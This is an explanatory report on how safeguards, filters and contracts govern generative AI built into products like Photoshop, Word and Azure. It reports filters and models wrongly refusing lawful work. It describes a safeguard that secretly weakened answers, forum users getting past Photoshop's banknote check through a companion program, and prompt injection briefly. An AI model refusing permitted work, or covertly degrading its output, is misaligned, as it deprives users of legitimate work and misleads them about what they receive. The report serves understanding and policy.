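# Safeguards for generative AI built into creative and productivity software

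## How generative features enter existing software, and who controls each step

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, video or sound from an instruction. Many people first used it in chatbots such as ChatGPT, which do little else. It is now also built into programs that people already had for other work. Photoshop, Adobe's image editor, can fill part of a photograph from a typed description, Microsoft Word can draft a letter, and Excel can suggest a formula. A generative AI function inside software that has other main uses is called an embedded feature. Often the company that sells the software did not make the model. Several organisations then share responsibility for preventing misuse, protecting confidential files and answering for mistakes, and outsiders cannot always tell which of them is doing what.

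Four parties share the control. The model provider develops an AI model and supplies it to others. The integrator is the software company that builds the model into its product. The administrator manages the software's settings for an organisation, and the end user is the person who uses the feature. (A freelancer usually has no administrator, so one layer of control drops out.) Suppose a designer at an agency uses a Google model inside Photoshop:

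| Party | Who it is here | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Google | The instruction and image content that reach its model; the model's known weaknesses | The model, its own checks, and whether to keep offering it |
| Integrator | Adobe | The account, the instruction, the uploaded content and the result | Which models appear in which features, what Photoshop sends, what the file records |
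| Administrator | The agency's IT manager | Which staff have access to which models | That access, and the office network |
| End user | The designer | The whole picture, where it came from and what it is for | The choice of model, the selection, the instruction, and whether to keep the result |

The designer knows the most about the purpose of the edit and probably the least about the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split in AI supply chains generally. Developers know how their models fail but not how people will use them, and the users, who do know, may never hear about the failures. Companies tend not to share what they know about risks, most likely for commercial reasons. A company may also create a risk without realising it, and some risks appear only when one firm's model is combined with another firm's software.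 Reed and colleagues are writing about AI agents that act on their own in regulated trades such as finance. A designer who looks at each result before saving it has more control than a bank with an autonomous agent, but she knows no more about the model.

### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the integrator uses its own model. Adobe, for example, trains and hosts the Firefly models. Adobe (2025) states in the fact sheet *Adobe Firefly for Enterprise* that its own teams test for biased and harmful results and that it logs generations for 90 days. Because Adobe is both model provider and integrator, anyone investigating a bad result has one set of tests and logs to ask for.

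A third-party model, which Adobe calls a "partner model", comes from a company other than the integrator. The software reaches it through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's model. According to SiliconANGLE's *Adobe expands Photoshop and Firefly Boards with new generative AI tools* (2025), Adobe added the first two partner models to Photoshop in September 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 Kontext Pro. Both went into Generative Fill, a feature that already ran on Firefly. The selection changes quickly, and by 10 November 2026, when Adobe last updated its help page on partner models, Google was retiring Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Generative Fill offered Gemini 3, Gemini 3.1 and FLUX.2.

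Responsibility for testing depends on who owns the model. Adobe leaves harm and bias testing of partner models to their owners and "does not validate the partner's attestations" (Adobe, 2026, fact sheet *Partner Models in Adobe Creative Cloud*). A designer who switches from Firefly to Gemini in a menu therefore keeps the same feature but uses a model that Adobe does not vouch for in the same way.

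A plugin is an add-on, often made by another company, that runs inside a host program. Its maker can connect it to a model of their choice, and its requests may then bypass the host company's servers. Any checks and records the integrator applies on those servers would not cover requests that bypass them. Outside AI agents have also been able to operate the main Creative Cloud apps since November 2026, as Hale (2026) reported in *Adobe wants you to spend less time editing and more time creating*.

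The last possibility is a model that runs on the user's own device. The picture stays on the machine, which suits confidential work, but the model provider cannot see, log or stop requests. Any check has to run in the local software, where a determined user has time and opportunity to remove it.

### One request, from Photoshop to Google and back

A designer whose company has an enterprise subscription might want to change the wine glass in a photograph of a restaurant table into a champagne flute. Adobe's March 2026 fact sheet describes the path such a request takes, and the November 2026 help page adds some details.

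1. She signs in, and Adobe checks her identity and what her licence includes.
2. She selects the glass, opens Generative Fill, picks Gemini 3.1 from the model menu and types her instruction. Before she can use a partner model, she must accept a pop-up notice.
3. Photoshop sends the instruction and image content to the Partner Gateway, a service that Adobe runs. The gateway checks her generative credits, the units in which Adobe meters use. This edit costs 10 to 40 of them, depending on the size of the output.
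4. The gateway forwards the material to the model, which the partner hosts.
5. The model generates an image and returns it to the gateway. The partner may store the image first.
6. The gateway attaches a signed record of the image's origin, which Adobe calls Content Credentials. Adobe also saves the result, the instruction, the settings and any reference images to a "generation history" in the company's cloud storage.
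7. The result appears in Photoshop on a layer of its own, so she can mask it, adjust it or throw it away.

It is harder to tell how much of the photograph leaves her computer. On the help page, Adobe lists the typed prompt and any uploaded reference files, and calls this the minimum needed. In the fact sheet, Adobe adds that Photoshop also uploads masked or selected content, which may stay in a cache for up to 24 hours. Adobe does not specify in either document how much of the picture around the selection Photoshop uploads. It presumably uploads some, since a model can hardly match the light and perspective of a table it has not received. When partner models arrived, Adobe (2025) advised people in its user forum to start with either Select All, which selects the entire photograph, or the Selection Brush.

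Where the material goes is also partly an inference. The partner hosts the model, so material sent to Gemini probably goes to Google's servers, though Adobe's wording allows for a host other than the developer, since it attributes the promise not to train on customer content to "the developer/hosting platform". Adobe explicitly names the developer as the recipient of prompts and reference files only for the video models from the Chinese companies ByteDance and Kuaishou. It also does not list the designer's name or account among the things the gateway passes on. If Google does not receive them, it can refuse individual bad requests but would struggle to notice when many come from the same person.

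Customers have found all this hard to follow. In November 2025 a designer, N385499802kn4 (2025), in *Photoshop + Nanobanana*, asked Adobe how it kept files covered by a non-disclosure agreement from Google. (Nano Banana is the nickname of Google's image model.) An Adobe community manager replied that Adobe processes the content on its own secure servers and does not share it with third parties such as Google "for model training or analysis". The statement about training agrees with Adobe's published terms. But the reply could easily leave a designer believing that Google's model never receives the material. Four months later, Adobe's own fact sheet described a partner that hosts the model and may keep copies.

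The administrator, Adobe and Google can each stop the request before it gets that far. The administrator can withdraw Gemini from the designer's role in Adobe's Admin Console, or cut the connection altogether. *What does Photoshop upload when using AI Generative Fill* (simond22, June 2025), by another customer, describes a company that blocked the internet access the AI features need because nobody there could find out what Photoshop uploaded. Adobe can refuse the request at sign-in or at the gateway, or remove a model from the menu. Google can decline to generate, or retire the model.

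The administrator's documented controls determine who can use which models, but not for what kind of image. For example, they do not let the agency allow Gemini for product shots and forbid it for portraits. That would require a filter, which automatically blocks or flags a prompt, an uploaded file or an output. Adobe's ten-step account of the route does not mention any filters, though at least one of the two companies very likely runs them. The community manager said that prompts and results may undergo short-term review to prevent abuse, but Adobe does not show where on the route this happens.

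The edit leaves records in three places. The new layer in the Photoshop file holds the prompt and the name of the model, as SiliconANGLE reported when the feature launched. The generation history holds the prompt and the result. The picture carries C2PA metadata, signed data in an open industry format that records how content was made. According to Adobe's FAQ on content labeling, this metadata can include the app, the model, the date and time, an identifier, and whether AI generated the whole image or modified part of it. The user cannot switch it off. For Firefly, Adobe states that automatic Content Credentials never include the text prompt, and the same probably holds for partner models. A client who receives the exported picture could therefore learn from the metadata that a Google model altered it, and when, but not that the edit involved a champagne flute.

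### How this differs from a chatbot

Adobe lacks the advantages that chatbot companies and makers of single-purpose apps have. People who open a chatbot have chosen to use generative AI, and one company usually runs both the model and the interface. The maker of a single-purpose app, such as one for passport photographs, knows what its customers want and can refuse all other requests.

Removing a bystander from a hotel advertisement is routine, but removing the same bystander from a news photograph is falsification, even though the pixels and the instruction can be identical. A retoucher may lawfully work on bruises for a crime drama and skin for a swimwear catalogue, using requests much like those of someone who wants to fake an injury or humiliate a former partner. Only the end user knows most of what separates the two cases (who is in the picture, whether they agreed, and where it will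 appear). If Adobe or Google blocks edits by subject matter, it will stop some people from doing their jobs.

Some customers never asked for generative features. Adobe's stated approach is to let individuals choose whether and how they use generative AI in its creative applications, but they can only choose if they can tell which tools are generative. The Canadian Association for Photographic Art's *AI Tool Guidelines Permitted vs. Flagged Features* (2025) sorts Photoshop's tools into safe and flagged for the association's members, and it lists the Remove tool under both headings. The tool is safe with generative AI off and flagged on "Auto", which leaves that choice to the software. The guidelines also list the automatic setting of another tool, Find Distractions, under both headings, which suggests that the association was not sure how to classify it.

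Some professionals want editing software without generative features. Palmer (2025), a photojournalist and long-time Adobe customer, asked the company for a "Photoshop Neutral" that could edit images but not fabricate them. In November 2026 The New York Times told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 (Deck, 2026, *The New York Times prohibits Adobe Photoshop 2027 for freelance photographers*). In an email quoted in Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026), the newspaper explained that the new features use AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users". Adobe's installer removes the old version by default when the new one arrives, according to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026), and a photographer who wants to keep both has to find the option in the advanced update settings.

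### A precedent: banknotes

Photoshop had a built-in safeguard against misuse long before it had generative AI. CBS News' *Secret Software Angers Customers* reports that in January 2004, a customer complained in an online forum that the new Photoshop CS behaved strangely with an image of a $20 bill. Adobe then acknowledged that it had quietly added code to stop people from copying the world's major currencies.

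The request came from the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, a consortium of 27 central banks that had also designed the technology. Adobe left the technology out of Photoshop's instructions at the bankers' request. *Software Detection of Currency* (Murdoch, 2004), presented at a conference that May, reported that even the programmers who shipped the code did not know how it recognised a banknote. The banks also took an interest in Adobe's public statements. In a January 2004 email, Eugenie Foster of the US Federal Reserve Board judged the company's proposed comments fine "with few minor edits".

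The system stopped users from opening detailed images of banknotes. Kevin Connor, Adobe's director of product management, admitted that it also blocked lawful work. In a statement that a reader reposted in Larmon's forum thread *Photoshop CS Adds Banknote Image Detection, Blocking?*, he told designers who needed a banknote for a brochure to ask the central bank for an approved image. He described counterfeiting as a special case and denied that Adobe was becoming "Big Brother".

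Connor was responding to angry customers, who had filled Adobe's message boards with complaints about censorship and worried that copyrighted or adult pictures would be blocked next. Gene Spafford, a security expert at Purdue University, thought Adobe should have told its customers prominently, and wondered how closely Adobe had been allowed to examine someone else's code. Bruce Schneier, another security expert, saw no harm in the system because it did not affect anyone's privacy and it stopped casual counterfeiters.

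In its first days, the check did not reliably stop even casual counterfeiters. Forum members reported that older bills scanned without trouble. Larmon found that Photoshop refused a specimen image of the new $20 bill, while ImageReady, Adobe's companion program, opened it. Another member then passed a picture from ImageReady into Photoshop. These were amateur tests of a first version, but they exposed the weakness of putting a check in one program and not in its companion.

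Banknotes were also an easier target than generative edits. A $20 bill is the same object whoever opens the file, and a single body could represent the issuing banks and give Adobe a ready-made detector. No such body exists for faked injuries or altered news photographs, and no detector can determine consent or purpose from the pixels. Adobe still ships the banknote system and now explains it on a public help page, *Photoshop and CDS*.

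## Filters on prompts and outputs

A designer who swaps a wine glass for a champagne flute in an Adobe app will probably never notice a safety check. If she asks for something that looks violent or indecent, up to four kinds of check can stop her. The model may decline because its provider trained it to refuse such requests. A filter at the provider's API may block her instruction or the finished picture. Adobe may run its own filter, and it can also design the feature so that some requests are impossible to make. Different companies control these checks, and each check is made without some of the information that would make the decision easy.

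### Refusals trained into the model

Model providers train their models to refuse some requests. The model writes its refusal as ordinary text, which the integrator's software cannot easily distinguish from any other answer. A filter is a separate program and usually returns an error code. In a developer exercise in Microsoft's *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content* (May 2026), a request for help with the getaway from a bank robbery may trigger the default filter, which returns an error. A request for an offensive joke about Scotsmen may get past the filter, but the model may still hold back because of its training.

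It can be hard for users to tell whether a refusal comes from the model's training or from a separate filter. In a developer forum post titled *Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nano-banana) Safety Filtering Problem*, TKR_Josh described turning off every adjustable filter on Google's image model and still getting stock refusals, sometimes after the model had replied in text that it would make the picture. The developer asked whether this was a bug. The cause may have been the model's training or another Google filter, and in both cases the developer had no setting left to change.

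Only the model provider can change the model's training, unless it publishes the model's parameters. The model also cannot verify what people tell it. An integrator can add standing instructions that describe the product as a tool for film studios, and a retoucher can explain that the bruises in an image are for a crime drama, but anyone else could type the same words.

### Filters at the API: Azure as an example

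Microsoft sells other companies access to AI models, including OpenAI's, through its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft developed the filters used with OpenAI's models on Azure and now calls them "guardrails". An integrator that buys access to an OpenAI model this way gets both the refusals OpenAI trained into the model and Microsoft's filters.

The filters are classifiers, programs that sort content into categories. They rate each prompt and output as safe, low, medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The default settings that Microsoft listed in June 2026 block anything rated medium or high. Image models have extra prompt checks for content such as public figures, deceptive pictures of political candidates and characters owned by film studios.

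The definitions behind the ratings affect ordinary work. Microsoft rates pictures of wounds and scars as safe and light injuries as low, but autopsies and crime scenes as medium. A retoucher whose software used these defaults could add bruises to an actor but could not generate a murder scene behind him. Pictures of genocide in historical or educational settings are also rated medium, which is a problem for a publisher of history textbooks. For text, Microsoft lists history among the safe contexts but rates historical references to the Holocaust as medium, even when they don't endorse it, so a history teacher could not predict whether the filter would accept her worksheet. The filter might also work less well if she wrote it in Polish, which is not one of the eight languages in which Microsoft trained and tested the main text classifiers.

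An integrator can change some of these settings freely. The table follows Microsoft's *Configure content filters* (December 2025).

| Azure setting | Default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity threshold for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm | Blocks medium and high | Any customer, separately for prompts and outputs |
| Turning those four filters off, or letting them label content without blocking it | Not available | Approved customers only |
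| Detection of prompts meant to break the model's rules | On | Any customer |
| Detection of instructions hidden in documents | Off | Any customer |
| Detection of known text (such as song lyrics) and public code | On | Any customer, though Microsoft's promise to cover copyright claims can depend on it |
| Detection of personal information in outputs | Off | Any customer |

The filter for prompt injection, which is text hidden in a document or message that an AI assistant wrongly treats as an instruction, is off by default. The integrator has to switch it on, even though office assistants need it more than most products do because they read emails and files from strangers all day. The integrator must also mark which parts of each request are documents, as Microsoft explained in May 2026, so that the filter can locate the text to check.

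Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the main filters off, and Microsoft (June 2026) offers it only to those who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. In December 2025, nobody could apply to become such a "managed" customer. *Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026) describes the effect on a start-up that handles sensitive material. Bell had loosened the filters as far as he could, but Azure still blocked a prompt he considered harmless, and Microsoft rejected his application with the reason "Unmanaged". This is one customer's account, but it agrees with Microsoft's published rules, under which a customer's commercial relationship with Microsoft can matter more than the risk of its product.

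Some products need to handle content that filters are designed to block. Elhanafy (2025) was building a medical assistant and wanted messages about self-harm to reach it so that it could respond. Even with the self-harm filter at its lowest blocking level, the assistant sometimes did not follow its instructions or failed to finish. The filter may not have been the only cause, but it did not account for the product's purpose of helping people who write such messages.

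Integrators can also misread the settings. A low threshold is stricter than a high one because it blocks everything rated low or above. But Microsoft's June 2026 overview labels the low threshold "Least restrictive" and the high one "Most restrictive", the reverse of what its own descriptions imply. Anyone who trusted the labels would loosen a filter while trying to tighten it. According to the overview, an AI agent's filter settings also fully replace those of the underlying model, so an agent with light filters stays lightly filtered even if the model's filters are strict.

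Protection also varies between models on Azure. According to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* (June 2026), which covers an older portal, some image models start at the stricter low threshold, and customers can disable filtering on some deployments with a toggle. The toggle appears to conflict with the approval rule, although the two documents may cover different ways of setting up a model. In May 2026, Microsoft told customers that Foundry, its platform for setting up models, had no built-in content filtering for Anthropic's Claude models and that they should arrange their own. A software company that replaced an OpenAI model with Claude could therefore lose a layer of filtering, though Claude's own safeguards would remain.

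When a filter blocks a prompt, Azure returns an error and the integrator decides what the user sees. When the filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, presumably because Microsoft doesn't want its customers' products to stop working whenever a filter fails. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* (April 2026) explains that the reply then contains a note that the filter did not run. A cautious integrator has to look for that note and discard any answer that has it. If the text appears on screen as the model writes it, the user may read the beginning before the filter cuts it off.

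### What Google and OpenAI let integrators adjust for images

Google offers integrators two main settings for its Imagen image models. One is a graded threshold for blocking images, and its strictest value blocks the most, according to Google's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* (May 2026). The other sets whether images can show people of any age, only adults, or no people at all, according to Google's *Vertex AI V1 API* (April 2026).

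OpenAI's May 2026 reference for the GPT image models lists a single moderation setting with two values, "auto" and "low". WaveSpeedAI, a vendor, describes "auto" as the default and "low" as more permissive but still filtered.

Google's setting for people lets an integrator fit the model to the product; a kitchen-planning program, for example, could exclude people and lose very little. OpenAI's setting does not treat images of people separately. Azure's separate thresholds would let a film studio's software accept crime scenes while staying strict about nudity, but neither Google's nor OpenAI's setting would. Imagen has built-in filters, but Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* (August 2026) still says that developers must test the models for their own purposes.

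Google has reserved some of the permissive values for approved customers. In the forum thread *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a developer using an older model had set it to allow adults and to block only the most severe content. A prompt for a dog walking in a sunny park worked, but when the developer added a man in a jogging suit, the request failed with an error message that the account lacked approval to generate people. In another thread, *Blocked from Paid Video Feature (Veo/Imagen) due to Allowlist Error 17301594*, a paying customer believed that his project needed approval for the setting that allows children, and complained that his free support plan gave him no way to file a technical request. These are two individual complaints, and Google may have changed its rules since, but small customers seem to have had trouble getting exceptions from Google as well as from Microsoft.

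In December 2026, OpenAI recommended, but did not require, that integrators attach a scrambled identifier for each end user to every image request. Requests from the same person would then carry the same code without revealing a name, which would help OpenAI judge each request in context.

### Safeguards on the Claude Fable models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also concerned that people could use the knowledge of hacking or biology in its most capable public models, the Claude Fable family, for large-scale attacks. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that redirect some requests to a weaker model. It also offered Fable 5's underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers.

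According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* (October 2026), the company's own products automatically send flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5 and flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice and the name of the model that answered. Users can turn off switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. These products include Claude for Microsoft 365, so the switching already applies in office software. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A request for help with the layout of a toxicology report could therefore be flagged because of the report's contents, even if the user's prompt doesn't mention toxicology.

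An integrator that builds Fable into its own product has to set this up itself. By default, a refused request simply comes back without an answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* (24 November 2026) describes what the integrator's software receives:

1. The reply has the status code of a successful request. Software that looks only for errors will treat it as a success and may show the user an empty box.
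2. A field in the reply marks it as a refusal, and another usually names the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". Harmless work can trigger either of these.
3. If the integrator has opted in, Anthropic retries the request on a model that it recommends for that policy area, or on up to three models that the integrator has listed. Some refusals have no recommended substitute, including refusals of requests for the model's internal reasoning.
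4. The reply names the model that answered. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send later messages in the same conversation straight to that model.

The integrator's software can therefore detect which model answered, but the end user finds out only if the integrator shows it. A customer who pays for a product because it runs on Fable could use a weaker model for an hour and blame the software for the drop in quality.

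The integrator may also pay for refusals. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for requests in some areas, including biology, even when its classifiers block them before the model produces any output. The charge is meant to deter large-scale probing of the safeguards, and Anthropic chose areas where it measures few wrong refusals.

At the June launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure includes correct refusals and is averaged across all users, so a biologist would be refused far more often than a lawyer. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for professional biology research. In its documentation for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer wrong refusals than Fable 5 had at launch, but says the safeguards still trigger more often than on Opus 5.

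The safeguards also differ between models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* (October 2026) explains that Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable's, while Opus 5 does not switch models on biology questions. If an integrator upgrades from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, its customers in a hospital laboratory could therefore start getting answers from the older model again. Verified life-science organisations can apply for broader access.

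Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reported in June 2026 that one of Anthropic's first safeguards for Fable was meant to limit the model's effectiveness, without telling the user, on requests about building advanced AI models. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised, made the safeguard visible and promised to give API customers a reason for each refusal. Companies that build the model into their products had good cause to object, because deliberately weakened output looks like a fault in their own software.

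### The integrator's own filters

The integrator knows things that the model provider does not, such as which feature the user opened, what else is in the file and what kind of customer holds the account. It can use this information to set stricter rules, for example in a school edition. It still does not know whether the person in a photograph agreed to the edit. The integrator can loosen its own filter, but it cannot undo a refusal by the model provider.

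An integrator can also use a filter made by another company. WaveSpeedAI advises companies to run customers' prompts through OpenAI's free moderation model before sending them to OpenAI's image model, partly because this stops most forbidden requests before anyone pays for an image. Azure's filters already use classifiers from Azure AI Content Safety, a Microsoft service that customers can also use separately. An integrator on Azure that adds this service as a second filter may be running much the same test twice.

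When the model runs on the user's own computer and the program uses no online check, filtering depends more on the settings the program's developer chooses. Windows includes a small language model that other companies can build into their programs, and Microsoft lets each program's developer choose how strict the model's filter is (July 2025). The default level is medium, according to Microsoft's *Content Safety Moderation with Windows Copilot Runtime* (March 2025).

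### How much a second filter adds

An example with invented numbers illustrates how two filters combine. Suppose an embedded feature handles 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are abusive. The provider's filter misses 10% of abusive requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. The integrator's filter misses 20% of abusive requests and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones.

The provider's filter alone lets 10 abusive requests through. If the two filters make their mistakes independently, the integrator's filter misses 20% of those, so 2 get through. Among the 999,900 harmless requests, the provider's filter refuses 9,999. The integrator's filter refuses 2% of the remaining 989,901, or about 19,798, so together the filters refuse about 29,800 harmless requests.

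The filters may instead miss the same requests. In that case, the 10 that got past the provider's filter are among the 20 that the integrator's filter would miss on its own, and all 10 get through.

| | Provider's filter alone | Both filters, independent mistakes | Both filters, same misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive requests that get through | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless requests refused | 9,999 | about 29,800 | about 20,000 to 29,800 |

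(The range in the last column depends on whether the filters also wrongly block the same harmless requests.)

If the two filters make mistakes independently, adding the second stops 8 more abusive requests and refuses almost 20,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 2,500 for each abusive request stopped. That tradeoff may be worthwhile if the 8 requests are for sexual images of real people, but not if they are for rude jokes. If both filters miss the same abusive requests, the second stops no additional abuse but still refuses at least half as many additional harmless requests as it would if the mistakes were independent.

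Real pairs of filters probably fall somewhere in between. They may come from the same supplier or be weak in the same languages. Even filters with very different classifiers tend to lack the same information, such as whether the person in a photograph agreed to the edit. A second check would be more useful if it added new information, such as evidence of consent.

Even in the independent case, only about one refusal in 300 involves an abusive request, so an integrator that suspended people after a single refusal would punish almost only innocent customers. But the calculation treats each request as a separate event, and someone set on abuse can try again after a refusal, which is why companies watch accounts over time.

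### Limits built into the feature

An integrator can avoid some of these errors by designing the feature so that it cannot do certain things. The integrator could offer a fixed menu of styles instead of a text box, leave out styles it considers risky, or block edits to faces. Photoshop's banknote check is an old example. The integrator alone sets these limits, and the end user usually cannot loosen them. They do not depend on a classifier to infer users' intentions, so they also block users whose intentions are good.

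Developers can also design a feature to collect the evidence of consent that a filter lacks. A voice cloning tool, for example, can copy anyone whose recordings are available, and a filter on the script cannot establish whether the speaker agreed. The American non-profit Consumer Reports examined products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify for *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (2025). Descript's cloning tool is built into an audio editor.

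Investigators tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from existing audio. IT Brew (2025) reported that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked them only to confirm, by ticking a box or similar, that they had the legal right to clone the voice. Descript made them read and record a statement of consent, and Resemble AI also had a way to confirm consent. Consumer Reports considered these two products better protected but not secure, and concluded that the other four companies had failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

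The study does not show how often such safeguards fail. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the sample was small, that the study relied partly on the companies' own reports, and that some companies did not reply. Four out of six is therefore a poor guide to the whole industry, and the products may have changed since early 2025. But Descript and Resemble AI show that a company can require more than a ticked box and still sell its product, so the four companies that required only a ticked box cannot easily claim that nothing more was possible.

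### Lawful work that filters refuse

The evidence of too much blocking is weaker because it consists of complaints. In the thread *Vertex API image safety might be bugged*, a customer working on a magazine cover wrote that Google's API consistently refused a picture that contained nothing indecent. Trying a few dozen times and changing the safety settings didn't help. Google's Gemini app accepted the same picture.

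People post on forums when they have problems and rarely mention the thousands of edits that go through. Outsiders also cannot see the magazine cover to judge whether the refusal was wrong. But even rare wrong refusals can do commercial damage. The developer whose jogger request failed thought such filters made the model unusable for most apps, because customers will rewrite a prompt "at most once".

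The magazine cover also shows a problem for anyone who builds another company's model into a product. If Google's API is stricter than Google's own app, a designer may find that she can't generate a picture in her usual editing software but can in a free chatbot. She has no reason to suspect Google's filter, so she will probably complain to the company that sold her the software, which may not be able to change the filter.

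## Contracts and indemnities between model provider, integrator and user

A software company will probably answer a user's complaint by pointing to its terms of use. Contracts determine who has to act when someone breaks the rules and who pays when someone sues. The model provider has a contract with the integrator, and the integrator has one with the end user or the user's employer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, are an agreement between Anthropic and the customer that uses its API keys. If that customer is an integrator, the people who use its product do not sign these terms.

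A flow-down clause in a model provider's contract requires the customer to impose the provider's rules on its own users, so the provider can set rules for people it has no contract with. Providers usually choose to include these clauses, but California law requires one for labels on AI-generated content. An indemnity is a promise to defend someone against certain legal claims and pay the resulting costs. Software companies advertise the indemnities they give their customers, but the indemnities customers give in return get less attention and are often broader.

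### What Black Forest Labs requires of integrators

Suppose a company in Lyon sells photo-book design software and wants its customers to be able to tidy up their pictures with FLUX, Black Forest Labs' image model. Unless the company negotiates its own contract, it has to accept Black Forest Labs' *EU Developer Terms of Service* (2026) and *EU API Service Terms* (2026), both last revised on 26 August.

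The photo-book company must then bind its customers to a user agreement, an acceptable use policy and a privacy policy with terms "no less protective of us" than Black Forest Labs' own. "Us" means Black Forest Labs, so this clause mainly protects the model provider. A second flow-down clause, in the API terms, gives more protection to the people in the pictures. It requires the company's rules to be at least as restrictive as Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026), which bans realistic sexual, degrading or misleading depictions of real people without their verified, documented and informed consent. For integrators outside the EU, Black Forest Labs' *Developer Terms of Service* contains the first clause in nearly identical words.

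An integrator must end a customer's access to FLUX immediately if it learns that the customer has broken the rules, or if Black Forest Labs reasonably suspects that they have. Before suspending an integrator, Black Forest Labs promises reasonable notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the breach is too serious. Integrators do not have to offer their customers the same, so a parent suspected by mistake could lose the AI tools halfway through making an album.

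The two companies also accept different duties to look for abuse. Under the API terms, the photo-book company must use "reasonable content screening mechanisms" to keep forbidden material from reaching the model. Black Forest Labs does not define "reasonable", so the company has to guess whether a list of banned words is enough or whether it needs a classifier that can examine photographs. Black Forest Labs accepts no obligation to screen anything in advance, which it says may be impossible, but it reserves the right to do so.

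The integrator must screen only what users submit. Neither company promises to filter the finished image, although a harmless prompt can produce a harmful one. The developer terms leave that check to whoever uses the result, for instance by human review. Black Forest Labs may well run filters anyway, but its customers have no contractual right to them. The photo-book company also releases Black Forest Labs from claims over "the failure to implement adequate content filtering". The release probably doesn't cover every such claim, because another clause preserves liability for intent, gross negligence and injury to life or health. But if a harmful image gets through because of ordinary negligence, the photo-book company will struggle to recover anything.

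The photo-book company must defend Black Forest Labs against outsiders' claims that arise from the company's program or its customers' conduct, and against any claim by a customer. Black Forest Labs does not offer to defend the company in return. If someone claims that FLUX itself infringes their intellectual property, Black Forest Labs will obtain the rights, replace or change the model, or withdraw it. The company could therefore lose the feature and still have to deal with the claimant. Black Forest Labs limits its liability for ordinary negligence to the previous six months' fees, so a company that pays $400 a month could recover at most $2,400.

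### How Adobe's and OpenAI's terms compare

Adobe (2026) sets similar rules for its own customers in its *Generative AI Product Specific Terms*, which took effect on 23 April. The user is "solely responsible" for her input and for creating and using the output. The terms allow but do not require Adobe to block her input automatically if it believes the input violates the law, the terms or someone's rights, and to screen the output before she receives it. Adobe (2026) divides responsibility in much the same way for enterprise customers in its *Specific Licensing Terms for Adobe Generative Artificial Intelligence Features*.

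The user also owes Adobe an indemnity. The *General Terms of Use* of October 2025 (Adobe, 2025) allow Adobe to make her pay for claims related to her content or her use of the software, and to choose the lawyers. The photo-book company owes Black Forest Labs a similar indemnity. If the company copies Adobe's clause into its own terms, it can try to recover the cost from its customers.

OpenAI shares the risk somewhat more evenly. The May 2025 version of its *Services Agreement*, since replaced, made integrators responsible for everything users did through their applications. If a user broke the rules, OpenAI could ask the integrator to suspend the account, and could suspend it itself if the integrator was slow. But OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, indemnify API customers against many claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property. The 2025 agreement exempted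 the indemnity from any cap and barred OpenAI from materially weakening it without the customer's written consent.

| | Black Forest Labs to integrators | OpenAI to integrators | Adobe to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | August 2026 (EU) | Agreement of May 2025, service terms of November 2026 | General terms of October 2025, generative AI terms of April 2026 |
| Who answers for what users do | Integrator | Integrator | User |
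| When a user breaks the rules | Integrator must end access immediately | OpenAI may ask the integrator to suspend the user, then do it itself | Adobe may suspend access without notice |
| Filtering | Integrator must screen inputs; Black Forest Labs need not | Integrator must not bypass OpenAI's safety measures | Adobe may block inputs and outputs |
| Who pays if an outsider sues | Integrator | Integrator for its own application and content; OpenAI for many intellectual property claims | User, unless one of Adobe's indemnities applies |

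OpenAI's promise is worth more to an integrator than anything in Black Forest Labs' standard terms. This may be partly because a large company can afford a few lawsuits and can use the promise to win business customers. In all three cases, though, the party closer to the end user carries most of the risk for how people use the model.

### Third-party models inside Adobe's products

When an individual uses a third-party model in Photoshop, her contract with Adobe only partly covers that use. Under the April 2026 terms, Adobe applies its clause on third-party services, which makes her use of the model a matter "solely between you and the third party". She must follow that party's terms where they apply and be at least 18, although people can open an Adobe account at 13. Adobe offers these models "solely as a convenience" and may change or drop them at any time, so a freelancer could lose a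 model partway through a campaign that relies on its style.

For enterprise customers, the company's agreement with Adobe covers staff use of a third-party model when they spend Adobe's generative credits on it, and Adobe treats the model as part of its own products. The company needs no contract with Google to use Gemini in Photoshop, and any contract it does have with Google does not apply there. An agency that has negotiated strict rules with Google on storing client images would therefore need to negotiate the same rules with Adobe.

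A freelancer and an agency employee could use the same Google model in Adobe's software under different contracts. Adobe's terms direct the freelancer to Google with any complaint about the model's output, while the employee's company can take it up with Adobe.

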